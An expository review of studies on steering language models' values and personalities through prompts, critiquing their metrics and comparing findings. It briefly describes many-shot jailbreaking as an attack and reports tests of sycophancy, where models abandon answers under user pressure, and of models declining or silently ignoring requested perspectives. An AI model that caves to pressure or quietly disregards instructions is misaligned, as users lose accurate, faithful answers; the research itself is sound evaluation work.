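Miehling and colleagues tested two Llama models from Meta, two Granite models from IBM and two Phi-3 models from Microsoft. All six are small and long out of date, so apart from what they show about the measure, the results are only of historical interest. The table gives the average indices for two of the models after they were given a single principle. The shares of available room are approximate because the defaults are averages over all 32 dimensions, while the indices cover only some of them.

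| | Llama-3-8B | Granite-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average default | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Reported index, up | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Reported index, down | −0.56 | −0.16 |
| Share of available room used, up | about 88% | about 15% |
| Share of available room used, down | about 75% | about 24% |

The minus signs in the table don't match the formula, which gives a successful downward push a positive index. Under the formula, −0.56 would mean that Llama-3-8B rose by more than half the scale when told to go down. Its defaults would have to average 0.44 or less for that to be possible, and only six of the 32 are that low. The minus signs almost certainly mark the direction of movement. The indices are signed to reveal pushes that backfire, but under the table's convention, a downward push that backfired would have a plus sign and could be mistaken for a success.

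By the reported indices, Llama-3-8B was about two and a half times as easy to push down as up. That difference disappears, and may even reverse, after accounting for how much room the default left in each direction. The two steered scores were 0.78 apart on average for Llama-3-8B but only 0.21 apart for Granite-7B, and differences in the models' defaults can't explain that gap.

"Up" and "down" also depend on how the dataset's dimensions are named. Many are named after traits developers want in an assistant, such as agreeableness, openness or an interest in science, so the defaults tend to be high. If the agreeableness dimension had been named "hostility" instead, the same behaviour would have counted as easy to steer up.

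The effect levelled off as the researchers added principles. This is hardly surprising for Llama-3-8B, since the first principle had already moved it most of the way to the maximum. Granite-7B was still far from the maximum, so that limit can't explain why it levelled off. Phi-3-medium sometimes moved less with more principles. Miehling and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which they did not test: a long list of principles resembles many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model continues the pattern. Training a model to resist the attack might also make it resist the list.

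A model with a low index may still be easy to steer by methods other than prompting. Miehling and colleagues chose prompts because any user can write one, but they accept that further training and activation steering are generally more effective. Miehling has since released *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a toolkit for comparing steering methods on the same task.

### What makes one direction easier

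Even after correcting for room to move, shifts may differ between directions because the model is harder to steer in one direction or because the prompts for the other are stronger. The IBM benchmark can't separate these causes because its upward and downward principles are different sentences. For example, it uses "It is important to be kind" for agreeableness and "I'm adversarial and antagonistic" for its opposite. The second is a far more extreme self-description, so it may have a stronger effect.

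The wording of the questions affects the defaults too. Llama-3-8B scores 0.99 for politically liberal views and 0.58 for politically conservative ones. Always answering yes would give 0.5 on both, so a tendency to say yes can't fully explain these scores. Some of the conservative statements may be mild enough for almost anyone to accept. If so, a default of 0.7 and the room left to steer the model above it both partly reflect how easy the statements are to agree with.

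*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the causes. It cites the IBM benchmark but keeps the wording of each push the same and swaps only the target, as in "A helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favor" one group or the other. It scores each push as a change in log-odds from the default. In its worked example, a model chooses to save young people 60% of the time and old people 40%. A push towards the young raises the 60% to 80%, a change of 0.98 in log-odds, while a push towards the old raises the 40% to 45%, a change of only 0.20.

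The IBM researchers tested five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and looked closely at cases where a model had no detectable default preference and so had about equal room to shift in either direction. Even then, one direction was significantly easier in 44% of cases in a task about whom to save from death, and in 39% of cases in BBQ, a test of social bias. Unequal room therefore can't be the only reason one direction is easier than the other.

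The evidence is weaker for values. In a third task, built on everyday dilemmas, the added sentence named a value instead of a group. Only 9% of the neutral cases were asymmetric, or 3% after correcting for multiple tests, although Blandfort and colleagues warn that neutrality is harder to define in this task. Across all three tasks, the strength of the default preference explained at most 17% of the variation in asymmetry. That figure doesn't apply to the IBM indices, because log-odds have no fixed cap and the default should matter more on a capped scale.

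Personality prompts show both kinds of difficulty, lack of room and resistance to change. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), openness starts near the ceiling, so prompts can raise it only slightly. Neuroticism starts low but is hard to raise even with strong persona prompts. The proposed explanation is that post-training optimised the models to be calm and agreeable. An index that combines room and resistance could give both traits the same low score for upward shifts.

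Another solution is to measure how a model's response changes as the steering gets stronger. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) does this for activation steering. It fits a straight line to the log-odds at different steering strengths and uses the slope as the measure, so the model's default determines only where the line starts. The same method could apply to prompts, using the number of principles as the strength, though a straight line would fit poorly once the effect levelled off.

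### Movement on other dimensions

The dataset labels each statement for only one dimension, so Miehling and colleagues could measure movement only on the dimension they were steering. They list this as a limitation. A model told to be agreeable might also become more deferential to authorities. The agreeableness index would not reflect this change, but the formula of Kovač and colleagues would.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* that such side effects were common when models rewrote texts. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also tended to make it more formal, though the request didn't mention formality. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. Reading difficulty is not a value, so these results suggest, but don't show, that steering values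 has the same problem.

Chang and colleagues also give each request a target, so a model can overshoot it. The IBM principles have no target, and a model gets the highest index by giving every answer in the requested direction. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study caricature and that they steered with single prompts instead of whole conversations. They also warn that yes-or-no answers may be a poor guide to what a model writes freely.

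### Steering as learning from context

Miehling and colleagues suspect that a model's controllability depends on how well it learns from examples in its prompt. They did not measure this kind of learning, but the more sophisticated models in their test tended to be easier to steer, and earlier research had found that larger models learn better from examples.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a more exact account of how a prompt and a default combine. They used statements from the same Anthropic collection, and their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, was also one of IBM's six. Instead of listing principles, they filled the prompt with questions already answered in character, up to 128 of them. They treat the model's answer as a belief that it should play the character:

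log-odds after the prompt = default log-odds + evidence from the prompt

Their full version, which also covers activation steering, predicted the model's probabilities in settings held out from the fitting with a correlation of 0.98.

If the equation also holds for principles, it explains why the IBM index gives lower scores to models with high defaults. A prompt that moves a model from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 1.35 to its log-odds. The same prompt would move a model with a default of 0.95 only to about 0.99, so its upward index would be 0.04 instead of 0.20, even though the evidence is identical.

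The equation may also explain why Bigelow and colleagues saw a different curve. By default, the model rarely matched their main characters, such as a psychopath and a moral nihilist. Its answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. Most of IBM's dimensions start above the midpoint, so an upward push would begin where that curve is already flattening. Downward pushes start further from their goal, yet a single principle moved Llama-3-8B by more than half the scale. One explicit principle may therefore provide as much evidence as many answered questions. If so, the index would partly measure how readily a model follows instructions, which is a different skill from learning by example.

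## Setting personality by degrees, and whether behaviour follows

Miehling and colleagues made their prompts stronger by adding principles, and the effect soon levelled off. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) instead use wording to assign a model one of nine levels of a Big Five trait, and check whether its questionnaire score matches. They then have models write social-media posts to see whether the personality also appears outside the questionnaire.

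They tested 18 models, including Google's PaLM family, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all now old. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 under a new title, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge). The figures here come from the preprint.

### Nine levels of a trait

The prompts draw on 52 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. Most of them come from a list psychologists already used to describe the Big Five. Qualifiers borrowed from survey answer scales set the level. Levels 1 to 4 are "extremely silent", "very silent", "silent" and "a bit silent". Level 5 is "neither silent nor talkative", and levels 6 to 9 rise from "a bit talkative" to "extremely talkative". Every adjective for the trait gets the same qualifier, so a prompt for level-4 extraversion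 describes someone who is a bit introverted, a bit silent, a bit timid and so on.

Each description also includes one of 50 short biographies, with a few details such as a liking for gardening, so each level produces a spread of scores. Five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies make 2,250 descriptions. Given each description, the model answered the 300 statements of the IPIP-NEO, a questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool, one at a time. That makes 675,000 answers per model. A trait's score is the average of the answers to its 60 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

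### Whether the answers measure anything

Before assigning any personality, Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether the models' answers formed a consistent pattern. They combined the 50 biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

To test reliability, the researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, among other measures. To test validity, they gave the same respondents a second Big Five questionnaire, with 44 items. Extraversion scores on the two questionnaires should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and much more strongly than extraversion on one correlates with a different trait, such as agreeableness, on the other (discriminant validity). The researchers wanted the difference between these correlations to average at least 0.40.

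| Model | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Correlation, same trait | Lead over other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, base model | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B, instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
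| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Every base model failed, regardless of size. The 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 all had correlations of about zero between the two questionnaires. This fits Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that base models of all sizes spread their survey answers almost evenly across the options. Larger instruction-tuned models generally did better than smaller ones.

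GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were highly consistent, but its scores for different traits also correlated at 0.55 on average. A general tendency to describe itself favourably or unfavourably could produce that pattern, so reliability alone doesn't establish that the model has five distinct traits.

The researchers also compared the trait scores with 11 other scales. In people, conscientiousness correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security, and Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated with these values at 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59. But all 11 scales are also questionnaires, and Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that agreement among questionnaires might reflect only a consistent way of filling them in, so they added the posts.

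### How closely scores followed the prompts

The next table averages the results over the five traits. The rank correlation measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the nine levels. The shift is the difference between the median scores at levels 1 and 9, which can be at most 4. For the last column, the prompt set all five traits at once, each to "extremely" high or low.

| Model | Rank correlation | Shift, one trait set | Shift, five traits set |
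|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.97 | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.94 | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 3.54 | 2.52 |

The rank correlations make the models look more alike than they were. Flan-PaLM 8B put the levels in order almost as well as the 540-billion-parameter version, but it covered only half the scale. Mistral 7B Instruct had a correlation of about 0.8. Its average shift was just 0.78, so its "extremely" high and "extremely" low characters were hard to tell apart.

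A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the steps are the right size. A model could shift mostly between "a bit introverted" and "a bit extraverted", barely respond to "very" and "extremely", and still score close to 1. GPT-3.5 behaved rather like this in tests by Kovač and colleagues, where the mildest wording had most of the effect of the strongest.

In both families with three sizes, larger models had larger shifts. The study doesn't show whether instruction tuning also makes the shifts larger, because the researchers didn't try to set the personality of base models, whose answers had already failed the reliability test.

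Setting five traits at once was much harder than setting one. Llama 2-Chat 70B's scores shifted less than half as far. Llama 2-Chat 13B still had a median neuroticism score of 3.79, well above the midpoint, when prompted for extremely low neuroticism. The smaller shifts may be partly realistic, because traits correlate in people and some of the 32 combinations are unlikely to occur together. But those correlations are weak, so they probably explain little of the difference.

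Setting one trait had only limited effects on the others, at least in the 62-billion-parameter model for which the researchers show the full pattern. Conscientiousness and neuroticism changed the most when the prompt targeted another trait, but they changed less than when the prompt targeted them directly.

### The social-media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues gave the same 2,250 descriptions to the largest model in each family and asked for lists of Facebook status updates about topics such as work, family and friends. They asked most of the models for 1.125 million updates each. They scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, software trained to estimate people's personalities from their real status updates.

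The posts clearly reflected the assigned level. Averaged over the traits, the rank correlation between the assigned level and the posts' personality scores ranged from 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The weakest single result was 0.47, for Flan-PaLM's openness. The models' questionnaire scores also correlated with their posts' scores, at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire measures a latent personality that also shows in what a model writes.

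The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The same prompt produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the two would agree even if nothing else linked them. For the four models, the assigned level correlated at about 0.95 with the questionnaire and 0.77 with the posts. If the prompt were the only link, the two sets of scores should correlate at roughly 0.95 × 0.77 = 0.73, which is more than the observed 0.67. The calculation is rough because it mixes two kinds of correlation, but it gives no sign that the questionnaire scores help predict the posts once the prompt is known. The nine levels also spread the characters evenly between the extremes, whereas most people are somewhere in the middle, and a wider spread raises a correlation.

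Some of the prompt's words also appeared in the posts, although the researchers had hoped the task would discourage this. When Flan-PaLM 540B wrote as an extremely neurotic person, its most frequent words included "depressed" and "nervous", both adjectives from the prompt. Its posts for extremely low openness expressed conservative political views. The researchers suggest this may reflect associations in the training data, but the model didn't need such an association, because the prompt for that level described somebody "extremely socially conservative".

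The posts do show that the prompt affects more than multiple-choice answers. Writing in character may be all that matters to a novelist or the maker of a companion chatbot, but it matters less to someone who wants a cautious personality to make an agent take fewer risks with their money.

### Decisions under a persona

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether the personality a model describes also guides its decisions. They used 12 instruction-tuned models, six small ones and six large ones such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B, and adapted four tasks from psychology:

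- In the Columbia Card Task, the model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game. More cards mean more risk.
- In a version of the Implicit Association Test, it assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, which can reveal stereotypes.
- For honesty, it answers factual questions, states its confidence, and then rates its confidence in the same answer again. The researchers compare its confidence with its accuracy, and the first rating with the second.
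- For sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma yes or no, then sees the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Changing its answer counts as sycophantic.

Without personas, the models' self-reported traits only weakly predicted their decisions. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction seen in people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of all its links in the human direction.

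Han and colleagues then assigned personas for two of the tasks. An "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" character should be more sycophantic, and a "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented" one should take fewer risks. They tried three wordings, one of which opens with the same sentence as the prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues.

They measured the effect by predicting from a model's scores whether it had received the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by about 50 (a coefficient of 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03, not significant). Depending on the wording, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and the risk-taking coefficient from −0.14 to 0.20. None of the risk-taking results were significant.

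These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a persona prompt installs a personality that governs everything the model does. They are weaker evidence that personas don't affect decisions, because the personas give the model little reason to act differently in these tasks. The card task tells the model to maximise its points. Suppose, for illustration, that 29 cards win 10 points each and three lose 50 each. After k winning cards, turning over another raises the expected score as long as 10 × (29 − k) is greater than 3 × 50, so the best choice is 14 cards. A model playing a disciplined, goal-oriented character has the same reason to choose 14 as a model with no persona. Likewise, a compassionate person need not give up a moral judgement because somebody disagrees.

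The human benchmark is also low. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. At 0.20, a persona that raised agreeableness by one or two standard deviations should raise sycophancy by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, which would give a coefficient of about that size in the 2025 regression. The best wording reached 0.32, within that range. The other results fall short of what a faithful imitation would produce, but by much less than the contrast between 3.95 and 0.03 suggests.

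The two studies also used prompts of different strength. Serapio-García and colleagues list around ten adjectives, each preceded by "extremely" at the top level, while Han and colleagues use three with no qualifier. Neither group tested its prompts on the other's tasks, so their results could differ because of the prompts as well as the gap between writing and deciding.

### Self-report and decisions measured against the same target

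Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *ActTraitBench*. They kept only the eleven tasks on which human participants' decisions correlated with their self-reported trait, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54. In each task, the model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains its choice. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, turns the number and explanation into a trait score from 1 to 5, which the researchers adjust to match the distribution of human scores.

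They gave 14 models personas with a target of 4 (high) or 2 (low) on each Big Five trait, and measured how far the models' self-reports and decisions were from those targets. The table shows the average distance for six of the models.

| Model | Self-report | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| GLM-5 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
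| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.92 |

In 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the target than self-reports, but the personas still affected the decisions. A model that ignored them would have an average distance of at least 1.00, because the targets are 2 and 4 and any score's distances from them add up to at least 2. All 14 models scored below 1.00 on decisions, and all except Qwen3-1.7B scored below 0.8. This is a much larger effect than Han and colleagues found, on tasks chosen because the trait is relevant to them. Part of the effect may come from the explanations rather than the decisions, since the judge reads both and a model could justify an unchanged number in character.

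An accurate simulation of people should show some of the extra distance in decisions that Yang and colleagues treat as a gap to close. Suppose a trait and its task correlate at 0.4, and both have an average of 3 and the same spread. People who rate themselves at 4 would average only 3.4 on the task, 0.6 below the supposed target of 4. Several models missed by about that much, though the published distances don't show whether they fell short or overshot. A developer who needs an agent to behave cautiously has less reason to accept a human-sized effect.

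The researchers reduced the mismatch between self-report and decisions by having a model state its traits, identify which ones the situation involves and plan a consistent action before deciding. This cut their measure of the mismatch by 21% on average across 13 models. On the seven models where they compared methods, only reminding the model of its persona achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. Some of the mismatch therefore seems to occur because models can describe the persona accurately but don't apply it to the situation.

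### Naming the trait or naming the behaviour

Broad traits may be the wrong thing to assign. Kocielnik and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the 2025 study, asked 11 models about their intentions in the task as well as their Big Five traits. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the intentions they reported correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the usual range for people. The correlation for Big Five traits was at most 0.07 on any of the three.

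Much of that agreement depended on the model having its own answers in its context. When self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, their correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Giving the models 30 different characters to play made their self-reports more repeatable but did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it. These characters had no target level of sycophancy or risk-taking, so the result concerns whether models' self-reports match their behaviour, not whether a prompt can move that behaviour in a chosen direction.

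When a prompt does target the behaviour, decisions can follow it closely. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly chose a location under threat from a simulated predator. Their appetite for risk rose with the level set in the persona, with a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 when the persona described risk-taking directly or through specific intentions. Personas built from Big Five statements still gave a correlation of 0.88, which is evidence against a general claim that personality prompts don't affect behaviour. But these personas covered a narrower range of risk and had the unintended effect of changing how the agents learned.

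Other decision tasks have given worse results. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which uses positions from the board game Ludo, instructions such as "play aggressively" mostly had weak and unreliable effects. When Anthropic's Haiku could either capture an opponent's piece or make a safe move, telling it to play safely raised its capture rate from 66% to 88%. A "greedy" persona generally had the strongest effects, probably because it included a concrete goal, to advance toward home. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) reports that the story around a task can override the persona.

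Concrete instructions seem better for producing a particular behaviour, but they are a weaker test of perspective controllability. A model told to be agreeable has to infer what an agreeable person would do, a step it doesn't need when told to advance toward home.

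## Ten models asked for values at set strengths

Most of the scores so far came from answers that models picked from a list. People who steer a model usually want it to write something, and a written answer can express a value faintly, strongly or not at all. Kim and colleagues, whose definition of steerability includes the intensity of each value, measured that intensity in short written answers from ten models. They presented the study, VALUEFLOW, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. The models they tested date from 2025 and newer ones now outperform them, but they include both large commercial models and small open ones.

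### Why direct ratings were unstable

LLM judges, which are language models that grade text, can give very different scores to the same written answer. Kim and colleagues asked five models how far the sentence "Stealing bread for my father who is going to starve" supports benevolence, on a scale from −10 (strongly opposes) to 10 (strongly supports). The ratings were −10, −8, 0, 7 and 10. The act is both a theft and a kindness, so either end of the scale is defensible.

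They then had several models score 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, either by rating each text directly or by ranking it against others. They converted the rankings to the same scale.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which judges disagreed about support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average change in score after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
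| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts is more supportive | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Some of the fall in variance, which looks like the most impressive result, may come from the conversion. To fit ranked scores onto the scale, the researchers divide them by the most extreme score for that value. This leaves most texts near the middle, where scores can't differ much. Dividing doesn't change a score's sign, so the drop from 48% to 29% is better evidence, though judges who ranked the texts still disagreed about the direction of 29% of them.

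Other research gives ranking mixed support. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably a single judge can tell better AI systems from worse ones. Direct scores from current judges had a reliability ceiling of 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark, and adding questions could not raise it. Comparing answers in pairs raised the ceiling above 0.95, though a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), however, found that irrelevant features that appeal to a judge reversed about 35% of paired preferences but only 9% of direct scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges forced to choose between answers of nearly equal quality often pick a different winner when asked again.

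All three concern the quality of answers rather than the values in them. Near-ties should matter less in VALUEFLOW because it compares each answer with texts from across the scale. Distracting features remain a risk. For example, a judge might mistake emphatic language for a strongly held value.

### From a ranking to a score

The method needs texts of known strength, which Kim and colleagues call anchors. For each of 32 values, they collected 10,000 short texts from existing datasets. Five models compared the texts in pairs and chose the one that supported the value more. A statistical model turned these choices into a strength for each text. Seven models then checked the strengths, and people reviewed any that at least two models had flagged as implausible.

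To score a new answer, the researchers draw five anchors, one from each of five bands of strength. The judge orders the six texts from most supportive of the value to most opposed. The researchers repeat this three times with new anchors and look for the strength that makes the three orders most probable, using the Plackett–Luce model. This model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the top text, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step,

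P(a text comes next) = e^(its strength) / sum of e^(strength) over all texts not yet placed

Suppose the anchors have strengths of 8, 4, 0, −4 and −8, and the judge places a model's answer between the 8 and the 4. If the answer's strength were 2, this order would have a probability of about 11%. At a strength of 6, the probability is about 72%, close to the highest possible, so the estimate from this ranking is 6. Now suppose the judge ranks the answer twice more against the same anchors, placing it between the 8 and the 4 again, then between the 4 and the 0. The best estimate from all three rankings falls to about 4.6. The study then applies a final adjustment to keep scores comparable within each value. If the same model scored 1.6 on the same question without steering, the prompt raised its score by 3.0.

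An answer that beats every anchor gets the same score as the strongest anchor, so the scale can't measure exaggeration beyond that point. A caricature may score the same as a merely committed answer.

### The requests

The ten models answered 500 questions, 100 from each of five collections of moral dilemmas, opinion polls and questions about values. One question is whether to give a large sum to charity or keep it for a personal luxury. The sample prompts limit answers to 100 words.

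The 32 values come from four theories. Twelve are from Schwartz's theory, including humility and face (concern for one's public image), which the study adds to the original ten. Six come from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Seven are duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and repairing harm, and seven are groups of human rights.

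For each value, the researchers requested four strengths: strongly reject (−2), slightly reject (−1), slightly value (+1) and strongly value (+2). They did this in two ways. In the first, they described the value without naming it, for example by telling the model that it was someone who strongly rejected the well-being of people close to them. In the second, they gave the model three example texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with, and told it to infer the user's values before answering. For benevolence, these texts ranged from "I did not helped an old lady up" (−7.5) to "Rescuing people from concentration camps" (8.5).

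The example texts are the stricter test because the model has to work out both the value and its strength. But they come from the same database as the anchors, so a model could score well by echoing the examples' phrasing.

The main results also don't fully measure control as the study defines it, which requires a model to match the requested strength. They report how far each answer moved from the default, so a model that overshoots a request to "slightly value" something looks more controllable than one that gets it right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models don't always match the requested strength, especially when asked to reject a value.

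### Which models moved

The models fall into three broad groups.

| Movement | Models | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Least | Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Almost no movement on values such as benevolence, even when told to reject them strongly |
| Moderate | Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b | Clear response to requests to value something, weak response to requests to reject it |
| Moderate | GPT-4.1, Mistral Small 3.1 | Medium shifts in both directions |
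| Most | Grok-4, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B | Large shifts, including steep falls in universalism and benevolence |

The paper puts Qwen3 and gpt-oss in a separate "weakly steerable" group, while the project page counts Qwen3 as moderate. The researchers drew the group boundaries by looking at the pattern of shifts, so a model's exact place in the middle of the table means little. The difference between the top and bottom is more reliable, because the groups came in the same order under both induction methods. Example texts mainly evened out the shifts, shrinking the largest and slightly increasing some of the smallest.

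Size doesn't explain the groups. Qwen3 and GLM-4 have about 32 billion parameters each, yet GLM-4 moved much more. Gemma-3, with 27 billion, moved more than GPT-4.1, a large commercial model. Phi-4, the smallest of the ten at 14 billion, was in the same group as Claude Sonnet 4, another large commercial model. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause, but the developers' training methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference matters.

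Kim and colleagues conclude that models "steer up easily, down rarely". Miehling and colleagues, by contrast, found that Llama-3-8B shifted further down than up, partly because its defaults left more room below. In Kim and colleagues' study, even a neutral answer, scored 0, could fall by 10 points, so lack of room can't explain the weak downward shifts. The form of the answer may explain the difference between the studies. Miehling and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model had to take a side. In free writing, a model can hedge, change the subject or refuse.

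### Which values moved

Averaged over the models, support for conformity and several of the moral foundations barely changed in either direction. Support for hedonism and most of the rights rose on request but fell little when the models were asked to reject them. Support for many of Schwartz's values and Ross's duties both rose and fell on request. Security mostly fell, because the models already endorsed it strongly by default, leaving little room for it to rise.

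These averages combine models that differ widely in how far they can be steered. Universalism and benevolence can move a long way in Grok-4 or Gemma-3 but hardly at all in Claude Sonnet 4.

Models' apparent resistance to rejecting conformity may depend a lot on how the request is worded. In a further test, Kim and colleagues asked models to reject a broad value either directly or through its parts. When asked directly to reject conformity, the models still averaged 4.7, which is clearly supportive. When asked to reject its two components, following rules and avoiding upsetting other people, they averaged −1.7. For benevolence, the two averages were close, at −3.3 for the direct request and −3.7 for the request through its parts. The word "conformity" may be too abstract to indicate what rejecting it would look like, so the 4.7 may not reflect an unwillingness to reject it.

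The shifts were about as large on questions unrelated to the value as on related ones. That helps a developer who wants an assistant with a consistent outlook, but it may be a problem for someone simulating people, because a real traditionalist presumably doesn't bring up tradition when answering unrelated questions.

The researchers also built versions of the anchor database in Arabic, Chinese and Korean, and steered Gemma-3, Mistral and Qwen3 on benevolence, power and achievement. The positive and negative requests produced clearly separate scores in all three languages. So the method isn't limited to English, although this test left out the two models that moved least.

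### Several values at once

A perspective normally involves more than one value, so Kim and colleagues also combined requests. When two values were compatible, such as benevolence and universalism, their effects roughly added together. Asking for one strongly and the other slightly shifted the answer towards the first, and swapping the strengths shifted it towards the second.

When told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, models tended to reduce one sharply while the other fell only a little or even rose. One possible reason is that the two values are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so few people reject both, and a model will have seen few examples of such a person. The failure to follow the request could therefore reflect a fairly accurate picture of how human values relate to each other.

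When a prompt included five values, the researchers requested one at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2, and rotated which value got which strength. The value at +2 largely determined the result. Negative requests usually moved answers closer to neutral on a value without turning them against it. When universalism was at +2 and benevolence at −2, answers generally followed the request for universalism, and benevolence ended up near neutral. Conformity could even fall when the researchers requested slightly more of it alongside a strong request for universalism.

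These patterns are tendencies averaged over models, and the format makes some of them hard to avoid, so the project page's term "composition laws" is too strong. In one example, the model must slightly reject independence, strongly reject excitement, strongly value pleasure, and slightly value success and power while answering the charity question in 100 words. Every sample answer to that prompt favours keeping the money, and pleasure is the reason that fits most easily. A value with no bearing on the choice will tend to come out near neutral, whatever its target strength.

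Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, propose a measure of how much steering one value shifts the others. A score for only the requested values would miss these shifts. Liu et al. (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, ranked the values in detail in the system message instead of giving each a separate strength. This improved models' match to the intended ranking by 14% when values conflicted.

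### How much of the resistance is refusal

A model may fail to adopt a perspective because it can't imitate it or because it refuses to. Kim and colleagues used a separate tool to count refusals. Refusals rose as the requests became more negative, peaking at −2. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss refused relatively often, while Grok-4 was among the least likely to refuse. Claude's refusal rate on universalism and benevolence exceeded that of other models by more than 20%.

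The two models in the least controllable group resisted in different ways. When asked to answer the charity question as someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them, Claude declined because doing so could "normalize harmful attitudes toward loved ones". Phi-4 rarely refused on these values. Its answer to the same prompt recommended dividing the money between the charity and the luxury, and praised the balance between altruism and personal fulfilment. Counting refusals would miss this answer, although it ignores the requested perspective as completely as Claude's refusal does.

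Even for Claude, refusals may not fully explain the result. The judge scores refusals like any other answer, and it probably rates one that defends loved ones as supportive of benevolence, much like a default answer. If a third of the answers were refusals of this kind and the rest fell by 9 points, the average would still fall by 6. For the average shift to stay near zero, either most answers must be refusals or many of the others must also shift little. The researchers report refusals and shifts separately, but recalculating the shifts without the refusals would separate unwillingness from lack of skill much better.

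Other weak responses look more like confusion. On the charity question, Qwen3 gave the money away and said this would hurt the people it was supposed to reject. When given example texts instead, gpt-oss wrote that the user would put the charity first, then two sentences later that the user would almost certainly keep the luxury. These are single examples, but they suggest that some models accepted the role but failed to work out what it implied.

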